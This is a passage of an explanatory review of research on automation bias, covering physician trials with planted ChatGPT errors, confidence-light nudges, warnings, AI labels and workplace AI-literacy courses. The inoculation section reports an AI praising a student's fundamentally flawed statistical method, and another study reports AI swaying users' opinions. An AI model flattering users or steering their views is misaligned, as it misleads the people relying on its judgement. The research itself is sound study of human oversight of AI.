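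For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the diagnosis they thought most likely, and up to three next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from. Under the rules in the registry record, choosing the best answer for the most likely diagnosis earned 18 points and a reasonable alternative earned 9, while no other item earned more than 1. In the original plan, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the most likely diagnosis was worth only 2 points. With the heavier weighting, a physician who accepted a wrong diagnosis lost a large part of the score, even if the rest of the answer was sensible.

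Physicians who received correct advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference reported in the preprint was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 8.3 to 19.7. On the most likely diagnosis alone, the groups scored 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points with an interval from 10.0 to 26.6. The second result adds little independent support because that diagnosis already carries the most weight in the main score.

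These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did not affect the other three, the loss on the faulty cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among physicians who read a wrong recommendation was presumably larger.

Not all of that loss comes from following bad advice, because the comparison group had correct advice to help them. A physician who recognised a wrong recommendation and ignored it would still have had to find the diagnosis without help, and would probably have scored lower than a colleague who had been given the answer. The trial therefore measures the difference between wrong and right advice, which is larger than the harm that wrong advice does compared with no advice. A third group without ChatGPT would have made it possible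 to measure that harm separately.

It is also unclear how much of the effect depends on the advice coming from a machine. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they thought they came from an AI system or a human specialist. Some of the apparent automation bias in Lahore may be the ordinary tendency to defer to a plausible consultant. If so, teaching physicians about language models would address only part of the problem.

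### Why the trial cannot grade the course

In the 2025 trial, physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course still did substantially worse when ChatGPT's advice was wrong. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial does not show whether they would have done even worse without it.

Popular accounts have missed this. The healthcare newsletter AI-Rx concluded from the trial that "This isn't an education problem" and attributed the loss to AI exposure, although both groups had access to ChatGPT. In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, Ashoo (2026) wrote that the investigators had found that AI literacy training "made no difference in automation bias". The trial instead supports his later conclusion that nobody can assume education alone provides reliable protection.

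To measure the course, researchers would need four groups: trained and untrained physicians, each with correct or faulty advice. The result would be a difference between two differences:

effect of the course = loss from wrong advice among untrained physicians − loss among trained physicians

Trained physicians lost about 14 points to the planted errors, but the trial did not measure how many points untrained physicians would lose. If untrained physicians lose 25 points, the course prevents 11 points of loss. If they lose 14, it prevents none. If they lose only 8, the course adds 6 points of loss, which could happen if it makes physicians overconfident in their ability to use AI.

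Such a trial would have to be fairly large. Judging by the width of the 2025 confidence interval, a trial that added 44 untrained physicians would estimate the course's effect only to within about 8 points either way. A course with a 5-point benefit could easily appear to have no effect. The organisers could still teach the untrained physicians after testing them.

The group's first trial does not fill the gap either. Its plan, Akhtar (2025), in *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, specified that all participants would take the training and that access to ChatGPT would be randomised. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that physicians with ChatGPT scored 27.5 points higher after adjustment (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2) and took about as long per case, roughly ten minutes. The paper concludes that this underscores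 the critical need for AI education. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, in the opposite direction from the newsletters, because the trial measured the benefit of having ChatGPT, not of taking the course.

A comparison with American research gives the course only limited support. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave physicians access to GPT-4, which did not significantly improve their main diagnostic score, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that a language model may help physicians more when they also have AI-literacy training. But the American and Lahore trials also differed in the country, the physicians and the model, and the Lahore physicians without ChatGPT scored only 42.6%, which left a lot of room for improvement.

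In Lahore, ChatGPT alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who used it. Goh and colleagues had found a similar gap, and *From Tool to Teammate* reports that one proposed explanation was physicians' lack of skill and experience with prompts. Training in prompts evidently did not close the gap in Lahore, though it may have narrowed it. The physicians still outperformed the model in 31% of cases, according to CW Pakistan. Qazi said these cases involved red flags and contextual factors that the model seemed to have missed.

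### A traffic light beside the advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes the third trial, in which the researchers accepted that trained physicians still need help and changed the screen instead of the training. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked through six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half saw the advice alone, and half saw it with a two-part nudge, which alters how people see a choice but leaves them free to choose.

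The first part was a line at the top of the panel giving ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. It was meant to give physicians a realistic expectation before they read the advice. The second part was specific to the case. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the screen showed the average as a number with a coloured light. The trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva gives the rules:

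- Red means that the average confidence is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange means that it is at or above that accuracy but below 100%.
- Green means that all three models are 100% confident. A standard warning stays on the screen even then.

Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% average 85%, so the light is red. Ratings of 100%, 100% and 97% average 99%, so the light is orange. A single rating just below 100% is therefore enough to turn the light orange for a correct recommendation, and physicians may learn to pay attention only to red.

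Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit is probably real, but it could range from negligible to nearly as large as the loss in the 2025 trial. Everyone in the nudge group saw both the accuracy figure and the light, so it is unclear whether the accuracy figure added anything to the effect of the light.

The 7.6-point gain is an average over cases with wrong advice and cases with correct advice. If the nudge had no effect when the advice was correct, it raised scores on the wrong-advice cases by about 15 points. If it also led physicians to reject good advice, and this lowered scores on the correct-advice cases by 5 points, the gain on the wrong-advice cases was about 20. A hospital would want to know which happened, because most of the advice its doctors see will be correct. It would also want to know how much time the nudge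 adds. The registered outcomes were the diagnostic score and the accuracy of the most likely diagnosis, and neither measures time or how often physicians rejected good advice.

The planted errors may have made the light seem more reliable than it is. GPT-5.1 was rating advice that someone had altered to be wrong, so it had a good chance of disagreeing. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, GPT-5.1 is more likely to agree with it, and the other two models may make the same mistake. The light could then be orange or green beside a wrong diagnosis. Testing the light on ChatGPT's own mistakes would show how serious this problem is.

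The light is also more like a second opinion than training. It shows physicians which recommendations to doubt, so those who do better with it may be no better at finding errors without it.

### Does medical expertise help?

Medical knowledge, as well as a course on AI, might help people catch more errors. Kücking, Hübner and colleagues examined this in *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, with 133 nurses and 77 physicians in Germany between November 2023 and January 2024. The participants judged from photographs of chronic wounds whether the skin at the edge had softened from moisture. They assessed six images alone and six with an AI recommendation, which was wrong for half of those six. Nobody had told them that the recommendation could be wrong.

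Participants with certified training in wound care agreed with 29% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 46% for the rest. Those who did better on the first six images also agreed with fewer wrong recommendations, and those who considered the system more useful agreed with more. Age made no difference.

This is encouraging, and the training was about wounds, not AI. But participants chose whether to take it, so those who did may already have been more careful or more interested. Some participants would also have given the same wrong answer without the AI system. Kücking and colleagues' analysis covered only wrong recommendations, so it does not show whether the specialists were better at telling good advice from bad (a higher d′) or just more willing to disagree.

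Experience offered less protection in a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
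|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups were about equally accurate with good suggestions, so those cases alone give no reason to prefer the most experienced readers. With bad suggestions, the most experienced readers got more than twice as many cases right as the least experienced, but still got most of them wrong.

People early in their careers seem to have particular difficulty detecting AI errors. Ashoo reports a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o, and 13% of the clinicians detected none. The group did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher. In a trial with 111 medical students, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading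 AI explanations made diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve them.

Together these studies suggest that medical knowledge helps physicians catch AI errors, but that years of practice do not ensure they will. The studies do not show that time spent studying medicine would protect physicians better than time spent studying AI, because none of them compared the two.

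### Giving an answer before seeing the AI's

Physicians can also protect their own judgement by writing it down before they see the AI's. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries answered 16 questions each. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw the system's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and gave a final answer. The wrong answers were the system's own, not errors planted by the researchers.

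Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones. When they had been right and the system was wrong, they kept their answer in 31 of 48 cases, or 65%. Schemmer's framework calls this share relative self-reliance. They kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source supported the system's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

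So an independent answer gives little protection against a wrong one that seems to be supported by evidence. A course could teach physicians to check whether a cited passage applies to their patient, as well as whether it exists and is on the right subject. However, the numbers are small, and the cause may partly run the other way, because physicians who already find an answer persuasive may read its sources more generously.

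The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* also gave their own estimate first. They judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells. In 67 of 560 assessments, an expert switched their answer to agree with the AI system. Twenty-nine of these switches corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one. The 38 are about 7% of all the assessments, but that total includes many cases in which the advice was right or already agreed with the expert. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, although the experts' estimates were less accurate when they had less time.

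Neither experiment shows whether answering first helps, because all the participants did it. *AI Consilium* summarises a trial by Everett and colleagues in which the AI system gave either the first opinion or the second. Both orders improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. That suggests physicians can commit to a view first without losing the benefit of AI, but the trial measured diagnosis in general, not which order helps people catch more of the system's mistakes. A future trial like the one in Lahore could settle this with little extra work by asking only half of the physicians for a diagnosis before the advice appears.

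### From six written cases to a clinic

In the 2025 test, half of the recommendations given to the faulty-advice group were wrong. Researchers choose such a high rate so they can learn something from only six cases, but the average loss in a hospital would depend on how often its AI is wrong. If each wrong recommendation lowers performance by 28 points and half are wrong, the average loss is 14 points. If one in 100 is wrong and the effect of each is the same, the average loss is about 0.3 points. That is too small for any manager to notice, although the patients whose physicians receive wrong advice are no better off.

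Each error could well do more damage when errors are rare, because people tend to miss a larger share of them, as airport screeners do with threats. A Lahore physician who noticed one bad recommendation also had reason to distrust the rest. The trial therefore probably overstates the average loss in a clinic and may understate the chance that a physician misses any particular error.

The usefulness of the nudge also depends on the error rate. Suppose the light turns red for 90% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones. If half of the recommendations are wrong, nine in ten red lights mark a real error. If only ten in 1,000 are wrong, the light turns red for 9 wrong recommendations and 99 correct ones, so only about one red light in 12 marks a real error. Physicians who trusted the light in the trial might start to ignore it within weeks.

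Written cases also leave out much of the work, because someone has already examined the patient, selected the relevant facts and included the laboratory results. In a consultation, the physician decides what to ask, and a wrong suggestion early on may steer her away from the question that would have exposed it. But she can also examine the patient again, order a test or wait a day, which she cannot do with a written case.

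Evidence from working clinics is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by doctors with and without a chatbot's help. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, and the notes did not differ significantly in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The doctors were evidently not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But such a comparison would not reveal a few wrong diagnoses accepted among hundreds of notes.

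Physicians also get feedback when real patients fail to recover, but this may help less than it seems. Khusainov (2026), in a Russian-language news report for Medical Insider, describes two online experiments by Vinas, Blanco and Matute with 223 physicians. The physicians decided whether to give a new drug to a series of fictional patients, after an AI system had classified each patient as more or less likely to respond. After each decision, they learned whether the patient had recovered. Many kept following the system's classification when the recoveries contradicted it, and in one experiment they did not realise that the drug had no effect.

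## Short warnings and labels on AI output

Telling people just before they start that the AI system makes mistakes takes much less time than a 20-hour course. Helena Matute, one of the psychologists behind the drug experiments with physicians, has also tested such warnings, in three experiments that compared warned and unwarned users of the same faulty system (Vicente and Matute, 2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*).

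### A diagnosis that anyone can make

The participants played doctors screening tissue samples for a fictitious disease. Each sample was a square of dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. Some participants were told that a mostly dark sample meant the patient was ill, and the rest were told this about a mostly light sample. Everyone practised without AI first and had to get at least five of the last six practice samples right.

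They then classified 60 samples, each shown below an AI recommendation of "positive" or "negative". The researchers had scripted the recommendations so that fifty were right and ten were wrong. The errors covered all ten samples of one type, which had 40% dark cells in the first experiment and 60% in the other two. None of these samples came up among the first ten, so participants began with ten correct recommendations. They never learned whether their own answers were correct, but they saw each sample together with its recommendation, so they could have caught every error by looking.

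Finally, the researchers switched the AI off and had participants classify 25 more samples alone. Five were of the type the AI always got wrong, and five were split evenly between dark and light and so had no correct answer. This phase tested whether people keep making the AI's mistake without it. Vicente and Matute call this inheriting the AI's bias, using "bias" for any systematic error. They first reported it in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023). *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025) also found that people who repeatedly used biased AI systems became more biased themselves, across several kinds of task.

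### What the warnings said and did

The first experiment gave 175 university students different information about the system before they began. One group read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. (The true error rate was 16.7%, which the researchers rounded.)

The second experiment tested a more general warning on 198 adults recruited online. All read that AI recommendations can help reduce human error. Half also read that AI systems are "not infallible" and can be biased and make mistakes. The third experiment repeated this with 243 people and added a group that read the warning but worked without AI throughout.

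The table shows how often people misclassified the samples that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | Message before the task | Errors with AI on | Errors after AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | about 14% |
| 2 | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
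| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% (AI off) | 6% |

There is some evidence for giving people an AI system's error rate, but little that the wording matters. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, students who read "20% wrong" did better on average than those who read "80% correct", but the difference was not significant. Vicente and Matute nevertheless conclude that it is better to emphasise the system's errors than its accuracy. The students who read "20% wrong" also did better than those who read nothing, but that difference was significant only in the second half of the AI phase. Once the AI was off, no two groups differed significantly. Earlier experiments by Kim and Song, which Vicente and Matute cite, found that people accepted fewer recommendations when they had a figure, however it was worded.

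The students who read nothing about accuracy followed the system most, yet they afterwards estimated that it had been wrong 22% of the time, which was closer to the truth than the other two groups' estimates. In the third experiment, more than 80% of the people who used the AI said they had noticed errors. People can evidently know roughly how often a system fails and still accept a particular wrong answer.

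While the AI was on, the general warning cut errors by nearly half in the second experiment but made almost no difference in the third. There, people with AI made mistakes on about 6% of all 60 samples whether or not they were warned, twice the rate of people working alone. Vicente and Matute accept that the warning did not stop people from following wrong recommendations in that experiment, and suggest that stronger measures may be necessary.

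They are more positive about the results once the AI was off. Warned users then did not make significantly more errors than people who had never had AI, while unwarned users did. But this doesn't show that the warning worked, because the difference between warned and unwarned users (15% against 24%) was not significant either. The evidence is stronger when the second and third experiments, which used the same messages, are combined. The combined error rates were 24% with the warning and 32% without it while the AI was on, and 14% and 26% once it was off. The gap once the AI was off is unlikely to be due to chance.

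The warning therefore seems better at keeping people from learning the AI's mistake than at keeping them from following it at the time. Perhaps a warned person still follows a recommendation but does not learn from it what the disease looks like. None of the experiments tested this explanation.

The protection did not clearly extend to the evenly split samples. In the first two experiments, the warnings made no significant difference to how often people classified these samples the way the AI would have. In the third, people who had used the AI did so more often than people who had not.

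### Who follows wrong advice

Unwarned students had an average error rate of 29%, but some must have followed most of the wrong recommendations and others hardly any. The standard deviation of their individual error rates was 37 percentage points, whereas it would have been about 14 if all of them had been equally likely to follow a wrong recommendation.

*Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (Vicente, Matute and colleagues, 2025) suggests who these people might be. In the study, 86 medical students did the same task without a warning. Those with AI help misclassified 35% of the samples the AI got wrong, and still misclassified 26% after it was switched off. The control group misclassified 1% in both phases. Students who made more errors also tended to find the AI more helpful (a correlation of 0.74) and AI advice in healthcare more trustworthy (0.51). The same pattern appeared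 in the 2026 experiments, but it was weaker.

This suggests that people who think highly of AI check it less. But the students answered these questions after the task, and someone who had not noticed the errors would think the system was helpful. A trainer would need to ask before the task to find out whether the ratings identify the people who most need help.

Studying medicine did not protect these students from the AI's errors, although the task required no medical knowledge. Similarly, DHInsights reports that the qualified physicians in the drug experiments were no better at spotting the AI's wrong classifications than lay people in an earlier study.

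### Greek teachers and a wrong mark

An "AI-generated" label is even shorter than a warning. People learn from it where something came from, but must decide for themselves what that implies. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested what teachers do with this information in a preregistered experiment, one whose plan they had published beforehand.

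The participants were 1,339 teachers in Greece with an average of 20 years' experience. Each saw a student's exercise in their own subject, with a list showing which of five answers were correct and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. For about half of the teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the rest, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers also decided at random whether to say that the mark came from a colleague or from an AI grading system. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers calculated how far it was from the fair one:

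gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and one who corrected it fully had a gap of 0.

| Proposed mark | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

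When the mark was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger under the AI label, after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics. The unadjusted averages differ by 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

The teachers' main problem, however, was that they corrected too little, whatever the label. Even when they thought a colleague had given the harsh mark, they left nearly half of the three-point error in place, although they had a list from which they could work out the fair mark. They did worse with lenient marks. Goulas and colleagues write that teachers override lenient AI marks and return to the fair grade, but the average gap was still 1.81 points, so most of the error remained. Some teachers may have had reasons for giving a different mark, such as rewarding effort. Allowing the fair mark to vary by a point did not change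 the findings about the label.

After marking, the teachers rated whoever had proposed the mark. They rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both cases, but the difference was smaller when the mark was harsh. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence, and their analysis attributes about 73% of the label's effect to perceived ability. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the ratings, because teachers who thought the AI less able than a colleague should have corrected it more. Teachers may also have chosen ratings that justified the marks they had given. Goulas and colleagues call this part of the evidence suggestive.

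Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, draws a simpler lesson in an interview with Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*: "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant". Familiarity with technology did not seem to help either. The label's effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, but the differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain.

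The Greek teachers knew how to mark, and the people in Vicente and Matute's third experiment who worked alone classified about 97% of the samples correctly. People who can do a task may therefore still fail to correct a mistake in it, depending on where they think the answer came from. More instruction in marking would probably not solve this. A one-sentence warning about the system's errors sometimes changed behaviour within 15 minutes, though it taught nothing about the task. Nobody has yet tried such a warning on the teachers. Megalokonomou told Dolan that she is developing a training programme for teachers on overseeing AI, and Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) says future projects will test simple, low-cost interventions.

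Other research also suggests that a label is a poor substitute for a warning. In *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) told some Spanish speakers that part of what they were reading was AI-generated. This did not affect how far they agreed with biased statements about gender, or how quickly they responded. The Debrief describes an experiment with more than 400 people in which labelling science posts as AI-generated made false posts more believable and correct ones less believable.

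### General and specific warnings

The warning "AI can make mistakes" applies to every system and gives the reader no specific action to take. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether more detail helps people who look up health information. In their preregistered experiment with 500 participants, one group saw only a standard disclaimer. The others first read a series of cards about the risks of language models. The cards were either general or specific to health, and some also explained why the risks arise.

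The cards lowered trust by about 0.45 standard deviations compared with the disclaimer, and the health-specific cards lowered it further. On average, though, they did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Participants who already knew more about AI gained confidence, while those who disliked analytical thinking lost some. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether the cards helped anyone catch more errors. Participants who trusted AI less but were no surer when to believe it may have just become more suspicious in general.

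Vicente and Matute's results do not show whether an error rate works better than a general caution, because they tested the two in separate experiments on different kinds of people. The error rate told people how often the AI failed, but not which samples it was likely to get wrong. A warning that the AI misreads samples with slightly more light cells than dark would have told people where to look, much as a rule card does, but they might then have stopped checking other samples. An experiment could measure how serious this problem is by comparing all three kinds of message and including some errors that the specific warning does not mention.

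### Distrust, rare errors and repetition

A warning could reduce errors just by making people reject more of everything. The teacher experiment can't rule this out for labels, because every proposed mark was wrong, but most of the recommendations in Vicente and Matute's experiments were right, which makes it possible to check. In their second experiment, warned and unwarned participants were both wrong on 6% of the correct recommendations for samples about as difficult as the ones the AI got wrong. Warned participants rejected 83% of the wrong recommendations, compared with about 70% for unwarned participants. If these averages are treated as one person's hit and false alarm rates, d′ rose from about 2.1 to 2.5, so the warning did more than make people readier to reject recommendations.

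This may not hold for material that is harder to check than the colours of a sample, because suspicious readers may reject it to be safe. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 study by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

One recommendation in six was wrong in these experiments, so an honest warning could easily sound serious. An employer whose system is wrong once in 200 outputs could accurately warn staff that 0.5% of its outputs are wrong, but many people would find that reassuring. Exaggerating the figure would be dishonest, and Vicente and Matute advise matching warnings to the system's real accuracy. The employer could instead tell a reviewer who reads 20 outputs a day that she will see a wrong one about every two weeks. This wording gives the same error rate and is harder to dismiss, but none of these experiments tested it.

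Warnings also seem to do less when people have nothing definite to check against. The Star's *AI can sway your opinion, even when you know it's biased* (2026) describes a study in which 2,500 people consulted AI while writing about issues such as the death penalty and fracking. Their views largely moved towards the AI's position, even when the researchers warned them about its bias. But warnings can fail even when people have definite evidence to check, as they did for many of the students in the Berlin experiments.

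The online participants in Vicente and Matute's experiments read the warning once and finished in about 14 minutes, so their results are weak evidence of how people respond to a warning they have seen every working day for a year. According to *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a study of disclaimers in AI, finance and medicine, people familiar with AI tools may start to treat repeated warnings at the top of the screen as background text. Some of its participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one said that it increased their confidence in the AI by making it seem aware of its limits. These findings are based on participants' comments and don't show whether they caught errors.

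## General AI courses at work and what the law requires

An ordinary office worker is more likely to take a general "AI literacy" course than any of the training described so far. These courses explain what AI is, how to use it and what can go wrong, and governments are backing them. The UK government is working with Google, Microsoft and IBM to train 10 million workers by 2030, and more than a million people have completed Elements of AI, a free Finnish course.

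Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026), in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, found no published evidence that any such programme, corporate or public, achieves what EU law requires of employers. They suggest several reasons. Employers mostly want staff to be more productive, so courses teach people to get good output rather than to recognise bad output. Nobody accredits the courses, so sellers gain little by testing whether people learn anything. Researchers designed the validated tests of AI literacy for students and the general public, not for people who check AI output at work. The physicians' course in Lahore doesn't provide this evidence either, because none of its trials compared physicians who had taken it with those who had not.

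In the UK, people who complete a short course on the government's AI Skills Hub earn a digital badge to show employers. The badge confirms that they finished the course but doesn't show whether they can spot AI errors. Velasco and colleagues oppose certificates in AI literacy until there is a valid way to measure it.

### What the courses teach about errors

Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, sets out eight learning outcomes developed while teaching two public courses, one for beginners and one on programming with AI. Three deal directly with errors. Learners practise deciding whether to accept an output, verify it or pass it to an expert, and they sort tasks by risk with a traffic-light scheme, in which a birthday poem is green and a clause in a legal contract is red. They study the signs that a system has invented something. They also learn roughly how language models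 work, including that the models generate plausible text instead of retrieving the truth. The other five are mainly about using AI well, for example by giving it context or choosing the right tool.

The traffic lights classify tasks rather than outputs. A bank reconciliation would presumably be yellow or red every month, so the accountant would know to check it but not which line to look at.

*AI literacy*, a web page from the German federal regulator Bundesnetzagentur, suggests three stages of training. Staff first learn basic terms, the history of AI and its general risks. They then study the technical aspects and risks of the systems they use, and finally train for their own roles. The guidance is not binding and does not mention practice in finding errors.

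Velasco and colleagues propose matching training to how people use AI. Everyone would learn that AI output can include made-up information. People who use AI in their jobs would also learn how their system fails, how to verify its output and when to escalate a problem. Those who oversee high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, would learn to recognise malfunctions and intervene. Only this last group would need a documented assessment of their competence. The employer of an accountant who uses a chatbot would only have to keep a training record and a written explanation of why the training suits her role.

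*Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) proposes a set of exercises instead of a syllabus. The table compares how far the four outlines cover the six skills a person needs to catch and deal with an AI system's errors.

| Outline | Skills covered | Practice on wrong outputs | Test of error detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komissarov | Knowing the system's limits, noticing misfit, deciding when to check, and part of recovering (when to escalate) | Yes, when failures come up during the course | No; students in the programming course have to build working software |
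| Bundesnetzagentur | Knowing the system's limits; employers decide on the rest | Not mentioned | No, though employers should evaluate their courses |
| Velasco and colleagues | Knowing the system's limits, deciding when to check, recovering; noticing misfit for overseers | Not specified | Competence assessment for overseers only, content not specified |
| Liu and colleagues | Forming an expectation first, noticing misfit, deciding when to check, recovering | Yes, with planted errors | Yes, but only as a proposal |

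None of the four teaches the work itself, and a general course can't, because its learners have different jobs. This is a serious gap because knowledge of the work seems to help people catch errors. In the German study of wound photographs, nurses and doctors with certified training in wound care followed fewer wrong AI recommendations than their colleagues.

### Inoculation: learning by being fooled

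Komissarov argues that learners need to experience an AI system's failures, not just hear about them. He bases this on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire proposed in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. A person who meets a weak version of an argument against their view realises that the view is open to attack and works out a reply, which prepares them for a stronger version later. According to the research Komissarov cites, this protects them better than hearing more reasons to keep their view.

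Researchers at Cambridge have used the idea against online misinformation. In one field experiment, they showed about 5.4 million YouTube users 90-second video ads containing weakened examples of manipulation, such as emotional language and false dichotomies. The ads cost about five cents per view, and people who watched them were better at identifying manipulative content afterwards.

Komissarov expects people learning to use AI to go through three phases. At first they are impressed and accept what the system produces. Then a failure frustrates or embarrasses them. Finally they learn which outputs to accept, which to verify and which to pass on. His courses try to bring about the second phase safely, starting with creative tasks, where mistakes do little harm, and moving on to factual and personal ones. In the programming course, an AI system with a voice teaches alongside him. He thinks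 mistakes shock learners more when they hear them from a system that had seemed socially competent, but he has not tested this.

His evidence consists of informal observations and two stories from the programming course, which had 57 students in autumn 2025. One student let the AI design a whole application, which gave wrong results during a live demonstration. The student called this "humiliating" and afterwards designed the overall structure without AI, but still accepted AI code for individual functions. Another student asked the AI for feedback on a statistical method. The AI praised the method, but a classmate immediately saw a fundamental error in it. After that, the student asked the AI what was wrong with an approach before asking whether it was good.

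Neither student caught the error. The demonstration exposed one error, and a classmate found the other. The stories describe the students becoming more careful afterwards, but nobody measured whether they later caught more errors. Komissarov acknowledges that he had no control group, gave no validated test before and after the course, and may have selectively noticed cases that fitted his theory.

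The misinformation research may not carry over to AI errors. A short video can teach people to recognise the features of manipulation techniques, but an AI error can look just like a correct answer. Komissarov points out two other differences: an AI system is not deliberately trying to manipulate the user, and his learners are building a new skill instead of defending an opinion they already hold.

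The Berlin experiments with failing automation are a closer test. Students who had met missed alarms in practice were much less likely to overlook the first one in the test than students who had only heard a warning, which supports his main claim. But practice with missed alarms did not help those students reject wrong diagnoses. This is evidence against his hope for "umbrella protection", meaning resistance to failures the training did not include. The programming student may have learned a similarly narrow lesson, about software structure but not code in general.

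Komissarov proposes a randomised trial that would compare an inoculation course, a course that only explains AI's failures, and no course. It would also measure how people use AI after a delay. The delay matters because inoculation against misinformation weakens after about 13 days without a booster. If lessons about AI fade as quickly, a yearly course would leave staff unprotected for most of the year.

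### Planted errors and work without the AI

Liu and colleagues propose that learners make their own assessment before seeing the AI's, record why if they change their minds, and work with advice that is sometimes good and sometimes misleading. Some exercises would contain plausible planted errors, and teachers would assess both whether learners recognised them and the quality of the finished work. Repeating the exercise on unfamiliar tasks would show whether the skill transfers.

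They also want teams to rehearse for periods when the AI is unavailable or producing poor output, and less experienced staff to do occasional tasks without it. If a junior accountant's reconciliations get better with AI but worse without it, the department is losing its ability to cope when the system fails. Teams would also practise getting a difficult case to someone who can solve it. This might reveal that every hard case ends up with the same specialist, which would make the team fragile even if it looks well coordinated.

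Reliance drills test whether individuals notice planted errors. Liu and colleagues suggest a trial that would also measure resilience by recording how long it takes for expert help to arrive and for the work to return to an acceptable standard. Few studies in this field have measured both error detection and resilience. Only some participants would get a safeguard, such as a step that makes them think before accepting an answer. Another condition would temporarily remove the AI.

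Nobody has reported results from such a trial. Liu and colleagues conclude from other research that resilience can be trained, but most of that research is about psychological resilience, which is closer to emotional toughness than to a department's ability to keep working. The effects are also small. One review of 37 studies of workplace programmes found that resilience improved by 0.26 standard deviations soon after the training and 0.07 at a later follow-up. The average trained person therefore did better than about 60% of untrained people at first, but only about 53% later.

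The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly found little evidence on how well resilience-building measures work. Its finding covers resilience across society, which is much broader than staff training, but it gives employers no reason to assume a course will work.

### Article 4: a duty to support AI literacy

The EU is the only jurisdiction that requires organisations in every sector to act on AI literacy, according to Velasco and colleagues. Article 4 of the AI Act has applied since February 2025 to "providers", which develop AI systems, and "deployers", which use them. It originally required both to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff.

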